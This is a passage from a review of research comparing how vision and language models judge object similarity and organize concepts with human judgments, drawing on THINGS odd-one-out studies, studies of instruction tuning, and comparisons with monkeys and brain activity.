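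To decide whether a model shares people's sensitivity to context, researchers need to compare how context changes the model's similarity judgments with how it changes people's. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) takes this approach, treating such judgments as having no single correct answer and testing whether models' judgments fit people's. Suppose that when the question changes from kind to size, people's similarity of orange and baseball rises by 0.6 and that of orange and grape falls by 0.5. A model whose similarities change by +0.4 and −0.3 responds to the new question in a humanlike way. If its similarities instead change by −0.2 and +0.3 in every repeat, the variation is systematic but not humanlike.

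Both measurement error and context sensitivity seem to contribute. Poor measurement could explain much of why GPT-3's ratings and free association scored low, but it is hard to explain the models' answers about size and kind, or the orderly shifts in word vectors, that way. The claim that language models lack a stable conceptual core is unproven, and it is largely untested for current models.

### A minimal set of checks

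A study that wants to make a claim about a model's concepts, and not only about its answers to one question, needs at least these checks:

- **Repeat the main task.** Ask the model the same questions with the options in another order and the instructions reworded, and report how well the results agree. Do the same for people by comparing two halves of the participants.
- **Add a different task with the same items.** Give it to people as well as the model. Without the human comparison, there is no way to tell how much variation is normal.
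- **Change the readout.** If activations are available, compare them with the model's answers, using at least two kinds of surrounding text. Choose the layer on one set of items and test it on another. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) goes further and compares human choices with separate components within each layer.
- **Match what people saw.** Include any reference image, instructions or other options that could have affected their answers.
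- **Score within categories.** Otherwise, a broad division such as tools and reptiles can make two tasks seem to agree on everything.
- **Separate clear cases from disputed ones.** *Cat, Rat, Meow* has at least 17 human judgments for each triplet, which makes this possible. If 12 of 17 people choose one word and 5 the other, the agreement score is (12 − 5)/17, or 0.41. A model that changes its answer between tasks on such a triplet is less of a concern than one that does so where all 17 people agree.

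## Where vision models agree with people and where they do not

Image models that classify photographs more accurately do not reliably judge similarity more like people. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured many networks' ImageNet accuracy, the share of photographs a network assigns to the right one of 1,000 categories, and their odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS. The correlation between the two was only 0.099, so ImageNet accuracy accounted for about 1% of the variation in agreement with people.

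The researchers also built odd-one-out questions from the broad categories of another image collection, CIFAR-100. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were much better at these questions, which follow an official set of categories, but no better at matching the groupings that people choose for themselves.

### What affected agreement

To find out what did affect agreement, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks that differed in one respect at a time. Networks with the same architecture (a common design called ResNet-50) but different training objectives varied substantially in odd-one-out accuracy. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the probability given to the correct category. Networks with the same objective but different architectures had similar odd-one-out accuracies, even though their ImageNet accuracies varied a lot. Within a family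 of networks, those with more parameters did not agree better with people.

Many networks that learn without category labels are trained on two altered versions of the same photograph, such as two different crops. A contrastive objective trains a network to give these two versions similar vectors and to give other photographs different ones. A non-contrastive objective only trains it to give the two versions similar vectors. Two contrastive networks, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, agreed with people better than three non-contrastive ones, even though the non-contrastive ones had higher ImageNet accuracy. Training a network to separate different photographs therefore seems to improve its agreement with people.

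The choice of training images matters, but the evidence is mixed and it is hard to predict which images will help. Networks trained on image–caption pairs, or on a private Google collection of labeled photographs called JFT-3B, agreed with people better than ImageNet networks did, most clearly after a linear probe. But these networks also differed from the ImageNet ones in size, and often in training objective. In a better-controlled comparison, networks trained on EcoSet, a collection intended to bring networks closer to human perception, agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet.

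After probing, the image–caption models and the JFT-3B model all scored between 60% and 61.5%, below VICE's 64% and the ceiling of about 67%. The image–caption models were trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but this sixteenfold difference had little effect on their scores. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that larger datasets alone were unlikely to close the gap.

### Why close scores can't identify the most humanlike model

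Among the probed models, an image–caption model and a network trained only to classify photographs had the highest scores, which were almost equal. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether such scores can identify the right model. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS. Then they used one fitted network to generate artificial answers, with as much random variation as people's answers have, and fitted all 20 networks to these answers from scratch. If the method works, the network that generated the answers should predict them best.

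More data helped, but even with millions of triplets, the network that generated the answers scored highest less than 80% of the time. Guessing would identify it 5% of the time, so the scores carry information. But the errors were systematic, with some networks repeatedly scoring highest on another network's answers. A major cause was the probe, which can change a network's arrangement of the images so much that different networks become hard to tell apart.

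In a real experiment the task is harder, because none of the candidates generated the human answers. A difference of about a point between two probed models is therefore weak evidence about which one organizes concepts more like people do. This problem affects the comparisons of objectives and architectures much less, because those also used the networks' unchanged vectors.

### Do newer and larger encoders do better?

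An encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector that other programs can use. Demircan and colleagues tested four encoders. CLIP, from OpenAI, and SigLIP2, from Google, learned from images and captions. DINOv3, from Meta, learned from images alone, and a masked autoencoder learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The researchers scored the encoders by McFadden's R², so the results can't be compared directly with the 60–61.5%.

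Their experiment does show that the newer encoders still differ from people. The further training described earlier, which used no human judgments, also improved all four encoders' predictions of people's THINGS choices. This training only applied a linear transformation to the vectors, so the original vectors must already have contained relevant information, but with different weights than people give it. SigLIP2, for example, separated organic things such as animals, plants and food from furniture, clothing and vehicles less clearly than the human concept space does.

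A correlation with people also needs a baseline, because some agreement requires no learning. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) compared human distances for 3,400 pairs of THINGS concepts with distances from raw pixels, which gave a correlation of 0.15, and from an untrained network, which gave 0.11. On another dataset, with only 45 pairs, the untrained network reached 0.53. The trained encoders in that study still left much of the variation in human distances unexplained.

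Whether scale improves a vision model's agreement with people depends on whether the network or its training data grows. Demircan and colleagues cite studies in which large architectures and diverse training data usually go with better agreement. This is consistent with the earlier result that making a network wider or deeper has no effect when the training stays the same, because large models usually also have more varied training data, which could account for their advantage. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) also reports that models with more parameters do not necessarily match brain recordings better. But the best-controlled evidence on size and similarity judgments still comes from ImageNet networks, and none of these studies varies size alone in an encoder as recent as DINOv3 or SigLIP2.

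### Animals and food, sports and royalty

An overall score can hide large differences between concepts. To find them, Muttenthaler and colleagues used only the triplets on which VICE predicted the human choice correctly, so that a perfect model would score 100%. They sorted these triplets into 45 groups, one for each VICE dimension. Each triplet went to the dimension on which the two objects people kept together had the highest combined value. For example, if people kept a dog and a wolf together, the triplet would probably go to an animal dimension.

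Networks represented food and animals well on the whole, but did poorly on sports-related and royal objects. The kind of training mattered more for some concepts than for others:

- **Animals.** Image–caption models did well on one animal dimension, while ImageNet networks did worst, even though ImageNet has many photographs of dogs. One possible reason is that ImageNet training rewards a network for telling dog breeds apart, but not for grouping all animals together.
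- **Vehicles.** Before probing, some ImageNet networks were the best and the image–caption models were among the worst.
- **Sports.** The image–caption models and the JFT-3B model did much better than all the others. A ball and a racket look nothing alike, but captions and varied photographs could link them.

The researchers also tried to predict each object's VICE values from the networks' vectors. For the dimensions that matter most to human choices, most networks explained over 70% of the variance, and the fit was progressively worse for less important dimensions. A dimension that affects few choices is harder to estimate, so VICE's values for sports or royalty may be less reliable than its values for animals, which may account for some of the decline. Unreliable estimates can't explain the differences between networks, though, because all of them were compared with the same human data.

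### Visual and semantic dimensions

Sorting triplets by human dimensions can show where a network fails, but not what it relies on instead. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for the network's own dimensions by fitting VICE to the simulated choices of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014. They found 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

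Two raters then judged whether each dimension was mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly semantic (such as "food-related"), a mixture or unclear. They did not know which dimensions came from people. They agreed on 82% of the dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP, which was trained with captions.

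Part of this difference could come from the task. People were told to focus on the object in each photograph, whereas the network's activations also reflect the background. Mahner and colleagues say the role of instructions needs more research.

#### Do the dimensions mean what their labels suggest?

The network's dimensions at first looked much like human ones. To check what the dimensions responded to, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicted an image's value on each dimension from the network's activations. The formula explained more than 75% of the variance for every dimension, so the researchers could also apply it to new images. They made heatmaps of the parts of a photograph that most affected a dimension, generated images with very high values on it, and edited the color, shape or background of existing images. The results mostly matched the dimensions' labels.

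Comparing the network directly with people revealed differences that these checks had missed. The researchers looked for images with a high value on a human dimension and a low value on the matching network dimension, or the reverse. On an animal dimension, the network gave very low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. A "string" dimension included objects that were merely thin and curved. A few pairs of human and network dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, and the rest matched less well. The overall correlation between the human and network similarities was 0.55.

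#### Do the dimensions drive choices?

Mahner and colleagues tested this by removing one dimension at a time and recalculating the probability of each choice. The dimension whose removal changed the probability most was the most relevant one for that triplet. The earlier example of a cat, a dog and a spoon shows how this works:

| Dimensions kept | Similarity of cat and dog | Similarity of cat and spoon | Similarity of dog and spoon | Probability that the spoon is the odd one out |
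|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and household | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Household only | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Animal only | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

Removing "animal" lowers the probability from 0.46 to 0.33, while removing "household" hardly changes it. The choice of the spoon therefore depends on "animal".

Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions were the most relevant to people's choices, while visual and mixed dimensions were the most relevant to the network's. This contrast was even stronger than the one in the dimensions themselves. In many triplets, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons. For example, a network might pair a lemon with a tennis ball because both are yellow and round, even when people choose the same pair for another reason.

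This test removes dimensions from the fitted spaces, not from the network or people's minds, so it shows which dimensions the predicted choices depend on. The edited images give more direct evidence about the network because they changed its input, but there is no equivalent experiment for the people.

### Broad and fine similarity

For the *Levels* triplets, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared people's response times with models' uncertainty, measured by how close together a model's probabilities for the three options were. If people and models had difficulty with the same triplets, response times and uncertainty would rise together. They were hardly correlated for broad comparisons between categories (−0.01 to 0.18) or fine ones within a category (0.05 to 0.16). The correlation was stronger (0.21 to 0.43) when two images shared a category and the third did not. Image–caption models predicted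 people's choices as well as the better image-only models at every level, and sometimes slightly better.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied two ordinary classifiers and four general-purpose encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3). They report that the models generally agree with people well on fine visual similarity, with little difference between models, and less well on broad similarity. They also asked whether either kind of agreement goes with interpretability, meaning how well people can understand what a model responds to.

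The researchers first separated each model's activations into thousands of simpler components, called features, each ideally responding to one thing. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where in each image it responded. Some clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to respond. Others described the feature in words, and the researchers scored how well each description fitted the images and how well different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

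The table shows how each kind of agreement with people correlated with these three scores across the six models:

| Agreement with people on | Finding the location | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Broad similarity (*Levels*) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity (*Levels*) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
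| Which parts of an image matter | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Only the correlations in the first row were statistically significant. A model that groups objects into broad categories as people do may therefore have features that people can understand, while a model that matches people on small visual differences may not. But the researchers tested many possible predictors on only six models, so some correlations could have been significant by chance. The three scores also correlate with one another at 0.80 or more, so the first row is closer to one result than to three.

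Interpretability was not significantly related to how well the models classified images. All four general-purpose encoders had less interpretable features than the ordinary classifier of the same size. DINOv3 came closer to the classifier than DINOv2 did, possibly because DINOv3's training encourages features that respond to small areas of an image.

### Geometric concepts

Line drawings of geometric concepts remove most of the color, texture and background cues that a model can use in photographs of objects. Wang and Varma, in *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025), tested models on 43 such concepts, including parallel lines, symmetry and holes. Each trial had six images, five of which shared the concept. They calculated each image's average cosine similarity to the other five and took the image with the lowest average as the model's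 odd one out.

They compared eight models with results from earlier studies of people. One of these had tested the Mundurucu, an Indigenous people in the Amazon with little or no formal schooling:

| Group or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Western adults | 85.1% |
| Mundurucu adults and children | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 48.9% |
| ViT | 46.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet and one version of CLIP | 37.8% |
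| Western children aged 3 to 6 | 37.7% |
| Another version of CLIP | 33.3% |
| ALIGN | 24.4% |
| Guessing | 16.7% |

The two best models, DINOv2 and ViT, are both image-only transformers, networks that relate every part of an image to every other part. Across seven groups of concepts, their pattern of easy and hard groups was closer to young children's (correlations of 0.93 and 0.91) than to adults' (between 0.46 and 0.64). Models did particularly poorly on symmetry, where none scored above 33%, though the test has only three symmetry concepts.

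Some psychologists think that people are born with a sense of geometry. The models were not explicitly taught geometry and had no built-in geometric concepts, yet all but ALIGN did significantly better than chance. Wang and Varma think this supports the idea that children could learn such concepts from everyday experience. The result shows that learning from images can produce some sensitivity to geometry, but not that children learn it that way, since DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images.

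The ranking of the models is less certain. One trial is worth about 2 percentage points, so DINOv2 beat ViT by a single trial, and ResNet-18 beat the larger ResNet-50 by the same margin. (The models' percentages fit 45 trials, not 43, so the calculation may include two extra ones.)

Image–caption models were among the closest to people on THINGS but did worst here. Wang and Varma suggest that captions rarely describe abstract properties such as holes or rotations, so learning to match captions does little to train a model to represent them. The choice of layer may also explain the result, since Wang and Varma used the last hidden layer of every model. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found good matches with people across a range of architectures and sizes, but the best layer varied. Transformers trained on images and captions matched people best in their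 middle layers, while convolutional networks, an older type that includes ResNet, did so in their last layer. Testing every layer would show how much of CLIP's poor result comes from its training and how much from the choice of layer.

### Which distinctions depend on culture?

Mundurucu participants were sensitive to 39 of the 43 geometric concepts, so most of these concepts do not require schooling. Comparisons with animals can show which other distinctions can be made without any human culture. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, trained three macaque monkeys to sort pictures by more than ten rules. A monkey dragged each picture to one of two boxes on a touchscreen and got juice if the box was correct, with no other indication of the rule.

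The monkeys learned to separate animate from inanimate things with about 90% accuracy in four to six days. They also learned to separate natural from man-made objects, mammals from reptiles and amphibians, large objects from small ones, and indoor from outdoor scenes. In each case they could sort pictures they had never seen. They still did well when the researchers removed color or distorted the texture of fur, so no single cue of this kind explains the results. When the researchers grouped kinds of objects at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and did poorly on new pictures.

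Two rules gave a different result. On new pictures of fire-related and water-related objects, such as lighters and faucets, the monkeys scored between 46% and 64%, where guessing gives 50%. With objects from Western and Eastern culture, such as Easter eggs and mooncakes, they did no better than chance. Networks trained only on images scored similarly, with 53% to 75% on the first rule and 46% to 60% on the second. CLIP did better than chance on both, and people were almost perfect.

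Across all the rules, the monkeys' pattern of successes and errors was closest to that of image-only networks, while people's was closest to that of CLIP and SigLIP2. This suggests a rough division between differences visible enough to learn from pictures and feedback, such as that between an animal and a tool, and differences that depend on knowing where people use the objects, such as that between a mooncake and an Easter egg. The royal objects on which many networks disagreed with people may also require knowledge of how people use them, because a crown and a throne are connected by their role in society.

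The monkeys' success doesn't show that they understand what being alive means. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be bird versus fish or flying versus swimming, and only a new case, such as a penguin, can show which. Training with rewards is also rather like fitting a probe. It shows that an animal can use a distinction, but not that the animal would rely on it when freely choosing an odd one out.

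The monkeys grew up in a laboratory and had probably never handled a lighter or seen anyone use one, so they may have failed for lack of experience rather than lack of language. Wang asks whether monkeys with richer experience would learn these rules. Comparing the networks doesn't separate language from experience either, because CLIP was trained with captions and also on hundreds of times as many images as an ImageNet classifier. The people in the study were students and staff of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who probably knew both mooncakes and Easter eggs. Testing people who know only one of the two traditions would show how much the participants' near-perfect score depends on that knowledge.

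## Where language models agree with people and where they do not

Language models group objects by kind and use, much as people do, but unlike people they tend to give little weight to color and shape. Image networks rely on appearance more than people do when judging similarity.

Du, Fu and colleagues found this pattern by giving two models the THINGS odd-one-out task, with the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged (*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, 2024). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received each object's name and a written definition, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs and instructions much like those for people. The researchers then applied SPoSE to each model's choices and kept 66 dimensions, the same number as for people.

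### Shared and missing dimensions

Of each model's 66 dimensions, 31 for GPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. The shared dimensions included animals, food, electronics and transportation. But 0.4 is a low threshold, since a correlation of 0.4 means two dimensions share only 16% of their variance. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for livestock and wild animals, and both could count as matches by correlating with a single human dimension for animals.

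The human dimensions without a counterpart were mostly visual, such as "white", "red", "black", "tubular" and "spherical". Gemini had some dimensions for shape and texture, but none for particular colors. This fits the finding of Xu and colleagues that models match people's sensory ratings less well than their other ratings. The models also had dimensions that people lacked, including vegetables, headwear and frozen treats. People can tell vegetables from other food, but one broad food dimension may be enough to predict their choices.

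People's choices also depended on more properties per object than the models' did. Du and colleagues removed each object's weakest dimensions until the predictions became less accurate. To keep 95% to 99% of the original accuracy, they needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object for people, 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5, and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

In the study, the dimensions derived from GPT-3.5's choices predicted 56.7% of its new choices. The figure was 63.4% for Gemini and 64.1% for people. Each set of dimensions was tested on new choices from the source it was derived from, so these figures do not measure agreement between the models and people.

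The models' noise ceilings are also puzzlingly low. When the researchers repeated 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each, the ceilings were 65.1% for GPT-3.5 and 73.8% for Gemini. The temperature was 0.01, at which an identical prompt should almost always produce the same answer. Something else probably varied between repetitions, perhaps the order of the objects. If the order did vary, position bias affected many of the choices.

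To compare models directly with people, Du and colleagues collected two open models' judgments on every possible triplet of 48 objects. Similarities derived from these judgments correlated with people's at 0.51 for Llama 3.1, which reads text, and 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, which also accepts images. Similarities measured as cosines between the models' activations correlated with people's at 0.49 for Llama 3.1 and 0.42 for Qwen2-VL. The large gap between Qwen2-VL's two scores may arise because its cosines came only from the part of the model that processes images, while its judgments also drew on the language part.

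### The comparison with brain activity

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs of natural scenes. The researchers fitted a formula that predicted each dimension from CLIP's vectors for the THINGS objects, then used it to estimate the dimensions for the scenes, which the two models had never judged.

In one analysis, similarities based on GPT-3.5's dimensions matched brain activity about 60% as well as those based on the human dimensions. For Gemini, the figure was about 85%. The match was strongest in areas that respond to scenes, bodies and faces.

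Every estimate passed through CLIP, so part of the match may come from CLIP's own resemblance to people. But Gemini's dimensions matched these brain areas better than dimensions fitted to CLIP's similarities did. The formula works like a linear probe, and the weights learned from Gemini's choices seem to have improved the match.

### Do these concepts "emerge naturally"?

According to the study's title, humanlike concepts "emerge naturally", and according to a news item from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025), models can "spontaneously develop" them. Nobody set out to train the models to reproduce human similarity judgments, so the wording is reasonable in that sense, but it is misleading if it means that the models arrived at human concepts independently.

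People who already had these concepts wrote the training text. They describe wolves and dogs in similar terms because they think of the two as similar, so a model can learn that similarity by learning to predict their sentences. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* found that models organize concepts much as WikiData does, and concluded that they seem to pick up this collective knowledge from raw text. The written definitions also helped GPT-3.5 during the test.

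*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* offers evidence for a more limited claim, that a model can learn much of this structure without seeing or handling anything. When shown 24 descriptions paired with the words they define, then a new description without its word, LLaMA3-70B supplied the exact word for 89% of the THINGS concepts tested. The vectors it computed from the descriptions predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices, a little over halfway from chance to the noise ceiling. These results don't answer the objection, because the model learned to predict text that people wrote.

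The image network SimCLR, which Du and colleagues also included, is a better test because it learns from photographs without human descriptions such as captions or category labels. It produced hardly any semantic dimensions. This suggests that the language models' semantic dimensions depend on what people have written, although SimCLR is also much smaller and has far less training data.

### Sensory similarity from text

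In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use language models, which learn from human text, to study how much language reveals about perception. They compare the problem to landing on a deserted planet and trying to work out how its inhabitants perceived the world using only an archive of their writing. A model's performance gives a lower bound on how much information about perception the text contains, because a better learner might extract more.

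GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the similarity of pairs of sounds, colors and tastes from written descriptions, such as a tone's frequency or the code that specifies a color on a screen. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair. The table gives the highest correlation with people for each sense:

| Judgment | Correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
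| Color | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre (the character of a sound) | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The result for consonants is better than it looks, because the judgments of two halves of the human participants correlated at only 0.63, compared with 0.95 for pitch. The human judgments of pitch and consonants were new, so the models could not have memorized them.

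Western listeners hear two tones an octave apart as especially similar, and the models' ratings also peaked at exactly one octave. But the models received the frequencies as numbers, and a tone an octave higher has twice the frequency, so they could have detected the octave by arithmetic. GPT-4 mentioned the octave when explaining 10 of 13 such ratings, and may have combined arithmetic with what people have written about music. Shifting the frequencies slightly away from standard notes did not lower the correlations with people's ratings, so the models probably weren't just looking up notes.

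GPT-4's similarity judgments for colors had a correlation of 0.79 with people's when it received color names instead of codes, and 0.77 when it saw the colors, so seeing them gave no advantage over reading their names.

GPT-4 did less well at naming colors. It labeled 46 of 330 color samples "turquoise", while people used that name for only 15. In Russian, it used separate words for light and dark blue, as Russian speakers do, but put the boundary in a different place. It called 33 samples light blue and 18 dark blue, while people called 26 light blue and 29 dark blue.

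Given these results, the missing color dimensions in the study by Du and colleagues show that GPT-3.5 gave color little weight when the question did not specify a basis for comparison, not that it lacked the concept of red. A model can accurately judge how similar two colors are and still not use color when comparing a tomato with a fire truck.

### What predicts agreement across 77 models

Studdiford and colleagues compared the concept spaces of their 77 open models with the human one to find out which model features are associated with humanlike judgments. The highest Procrustes R² was 0.492, for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The researchers do not report what people would score on the same questions about the 128 names, so it is unclear how close 0.492 is to the best possible score.

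Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of agreement with people. In a regression that included the other features, instruction-tuned models had an R² about 0.13 higher. Wider layers and the ability to process longer texts also predicted better agreement. The regression explained 78% of the variation in agreement, but it can't prove that any of these features caused better agreement, because developers often change several at once.

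Agreement also correlated with scores on standard tests of ability, though by very different amounts:

| Test | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 0.74 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.71 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.68 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.61 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.56 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 0.36 |

BIG-Bench Hard alone accounts for about 55% of the variation in agreement (0.74²). Its scores correlate with IFEval scores at 0.44, so the two tests measure partly different abilities. Together they would account for about 70%, a figure calculated from their correlations with agreement and with each other. A high score in the similarity task thus seems to require both broad ability and the ability to answer in the requested way.

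### Does instruction tuning change the concepts?

Studdiford and colleagues relied on prompted answers, so their scores can't show whether instruction tuning moves a model's concepts closer to where people place them or only helps the model express what it already encodes.

*Cat, Rat, Meow* helps distinguish between these explanations. It compares the activations of 32 models with people's choices on 2,539 word triplets. For one triplet, people decided whether "rat" or "meow" was closer in meaning to "cat". Most chose "meow", but the activations of every base model favored "rat". On average, individuals agreed with the majority 82% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

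Three models appear in both studies in base and tuned versions:

| Model | Answers, base (R²) | Answers, tuned (R²) | Activations, base (accuracy) | Activations, tuned (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.13 | 0.32 | 77% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.44 | 77% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.10 | 0.46 | 66% | 79% |

The base models' answers scored about as low as unrelated random spaces would (roughly 0.16). Their activations agreed with people well above chance, so the activations already contained relevant information that was missing from the answers. For the two Gemma models, tuning more than doubled the score for answers but barely changed the score for activations, so it seems to have mostly improved how the models answer.

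Qwen's activations, however, improved by 13 percentage points after tuning, which is hard to explain by better answering alone. Minitron 4B improved even more, from 59% to 78%, while the Llama and OpenELM models hardly changed. Tuning thus seems to alter the similarities inside some models but not others.

*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reviews work showing that tuning adjusts how models attend to instructions and rotates some of their representations. These internal changes don't settle whether tuning also changes which concepts a model treats as similar, because a rotation doesn't affect cosines.

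Models saved at different stages of training also suggest that answering matters. OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.18 to 0.35 after the first stage of tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. A second stage, which used preferences between answers, brought it only to 0.36, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.24. The 13-billion-parameter version also made its largest gain in the first stage, but it did not drop later. (The study's Llama series shows no such early gain, but the model it lists as the base version appears to have had further training already.)

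### Why size seems to matter

The number of parameters correlated with agreement at 0.45, but it explained no significant additional variation in the regression. One reason is that a model's size depends heavily on the width of its layers, since doubling all the widths roughly quadruples the number of parameters in each layer. If wide models agree better with people, large models will too. The regression tests whether size still helps among models with similar widths, tuning and other features, and such models differ little in size. The result therefore doesn't show that developers could shrink a model without affecting its agreement with people.

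Comparisons within a family point to another reason. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models had these scores:

| Parameters | R² |
|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.085 |
| 4 billion | 0.438 |
| 12 billion | 0.431 |
| 27 billion | 0.460 |

In this family, the smallest model did very badly, but size made little difference above 4 billion parameters. Because a correlation across all 77 models combines these two patterns into one number, it can wrongly suggest that this family improves steadily with size.

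In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, the tuned version of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters matched people on 80% of triplets when the researchers used its activations, but on only 44% when they used its answers. For the 7-billion-parameter version, both figures were 79%. Small models may therefore encode humanlike similarities that they can't use to answer a question.

### Conflicting results on images

Training on images did not predict agreement by itself, but it predicted an R² about 0.10 lower once the regression included the other features. This is weak evidence that training on images reduces agreement, because the result was only just statistically significant and few of the 77 models had trained on images. One of these, Phi-3.5-vision, scored 0.400, while two text-only models of similar size from the same series scored 0.457 and 0.412.

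*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* is better designed to isolate the effect of images, because it compares text-only models with versions of the same models trained further on images and text. These versions often did better on written questions about categories, and the paper's explanation is that they made better use of knowledge the models already had.

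Gemini's good results in the study by Du and colleagues don't contradict this. The test gave Gemini and the human participants photographs, but gave GPT-3.5 text. Gemini's advantage may come from having images of the objects it was judging, rather than from any effect of earlier images on its concepts. The two models also came from different companies and differed in many other ways.

### GPT-5.4 and fastText

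Several open models agreed with people more than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more humanlike. GPT-5.4 may have judged similarity by a consistent standard that differs from people's, but nobody has tested this. The prompt may also have affected it differently, since Studdiford and colleagues used the same wording for every model.

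FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, also scored high, though it is far smaller than any of the language models. But it had an advantage because its score came directly from its vectors, while the language models had to answer questions.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* compared vectors from LLaMA3-70B and fastText. LLaMA's vectors predicted 52.4% of people's choices and fastText's predicted 43.5%. LLaMA had an advantage because its vectors came from definitions that settled which meaning of a word applied. A third system, with a separate vector for each meaning of a word, predicted 49.7%, so much of LLaMA's lead may come from resolving ambiguous words.

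Similarity tests of newer models are scarce, but *CogGym* (2026) compares several of these models with people on a much broader set of experiments. On 91 text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an R² of 0.59 with people's typical answers, Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.55 and GPT-5.2 had 0.51, against a human reference of 0.93. GPT-4o, a much older model than GPT-5.2, scored 0.52, so OpenAI's progress in other areas did not make its models' answers more humanlike on these experiments. On 82 experiments with images, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.58, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.45 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.47, against a human reference of 0.95.

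### Which concepts align less well?

Studdiford and colleagues also looked for the concepts on which models differed most from people by measuring the distance between each concept's position in a model's space and its position in the human space. The distance tended to be larger for concepts that were less concrete or less typical of their category, and for the ambiguous ones mentioned earlier.

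Within individual categories, R² was higher for furniture and containers than for animals and food, which the study counts as animate. Models may organize artifacts more like people do, but category size could also explain the difference. Chance matches are closer with fewer items, and the list has 7 containers and 10 pieces of furniture, compared with 20 animals and 31 foods. If all 30 dimensions varied equally, random positions would give an R² of about 0.9 for 7 items and 0.56 for 31. The real dimensions do not vary equally, so the bias would be smaller. Shuffling the items within each category would measure this bias and show how much of the difference remains without it.

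### Typicality within categories

Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models capture such differences in typicality, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. They took vectors from more than 40 models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters.

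First, they sorted the items into clusters by their vectors and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a much smaller model from 2018, reached 0.60.

The researchers then calculated the cosine between the vectors for each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated these cosines with people's ratings of typicality. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models designed to generate text. These figures come from the vectors that models assign to words before processing any context. The correlations were generally weaker in the layers that separated the categories best.

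Low correlations don't prove that the models lack this knowledge. The cosine between "robin" and "bird" may reflect how people use the two words, and a model might give much more humanlike ratings if asked directly. Even the THINGS space, which came from people's own judgments, did not show which animals people consider typical.

### Do models compress concepts more than people do?

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models "aggressively compress" concepts, while people keep more detail. They score a set of categories by

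L = I(X; C) + β × D

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. For eight items, it is 0 bits if they all share one category, 1 bit if they form two categories of four, and 3 bits if each has its own. D is the average squared distance between an item and the center of its category. The researchers set β, the weight on D, to 1. A lower L means a better balance between having few categories and keeping similar items together. Clusters from the models' vectors had a lower L than the human categories in every comparison.

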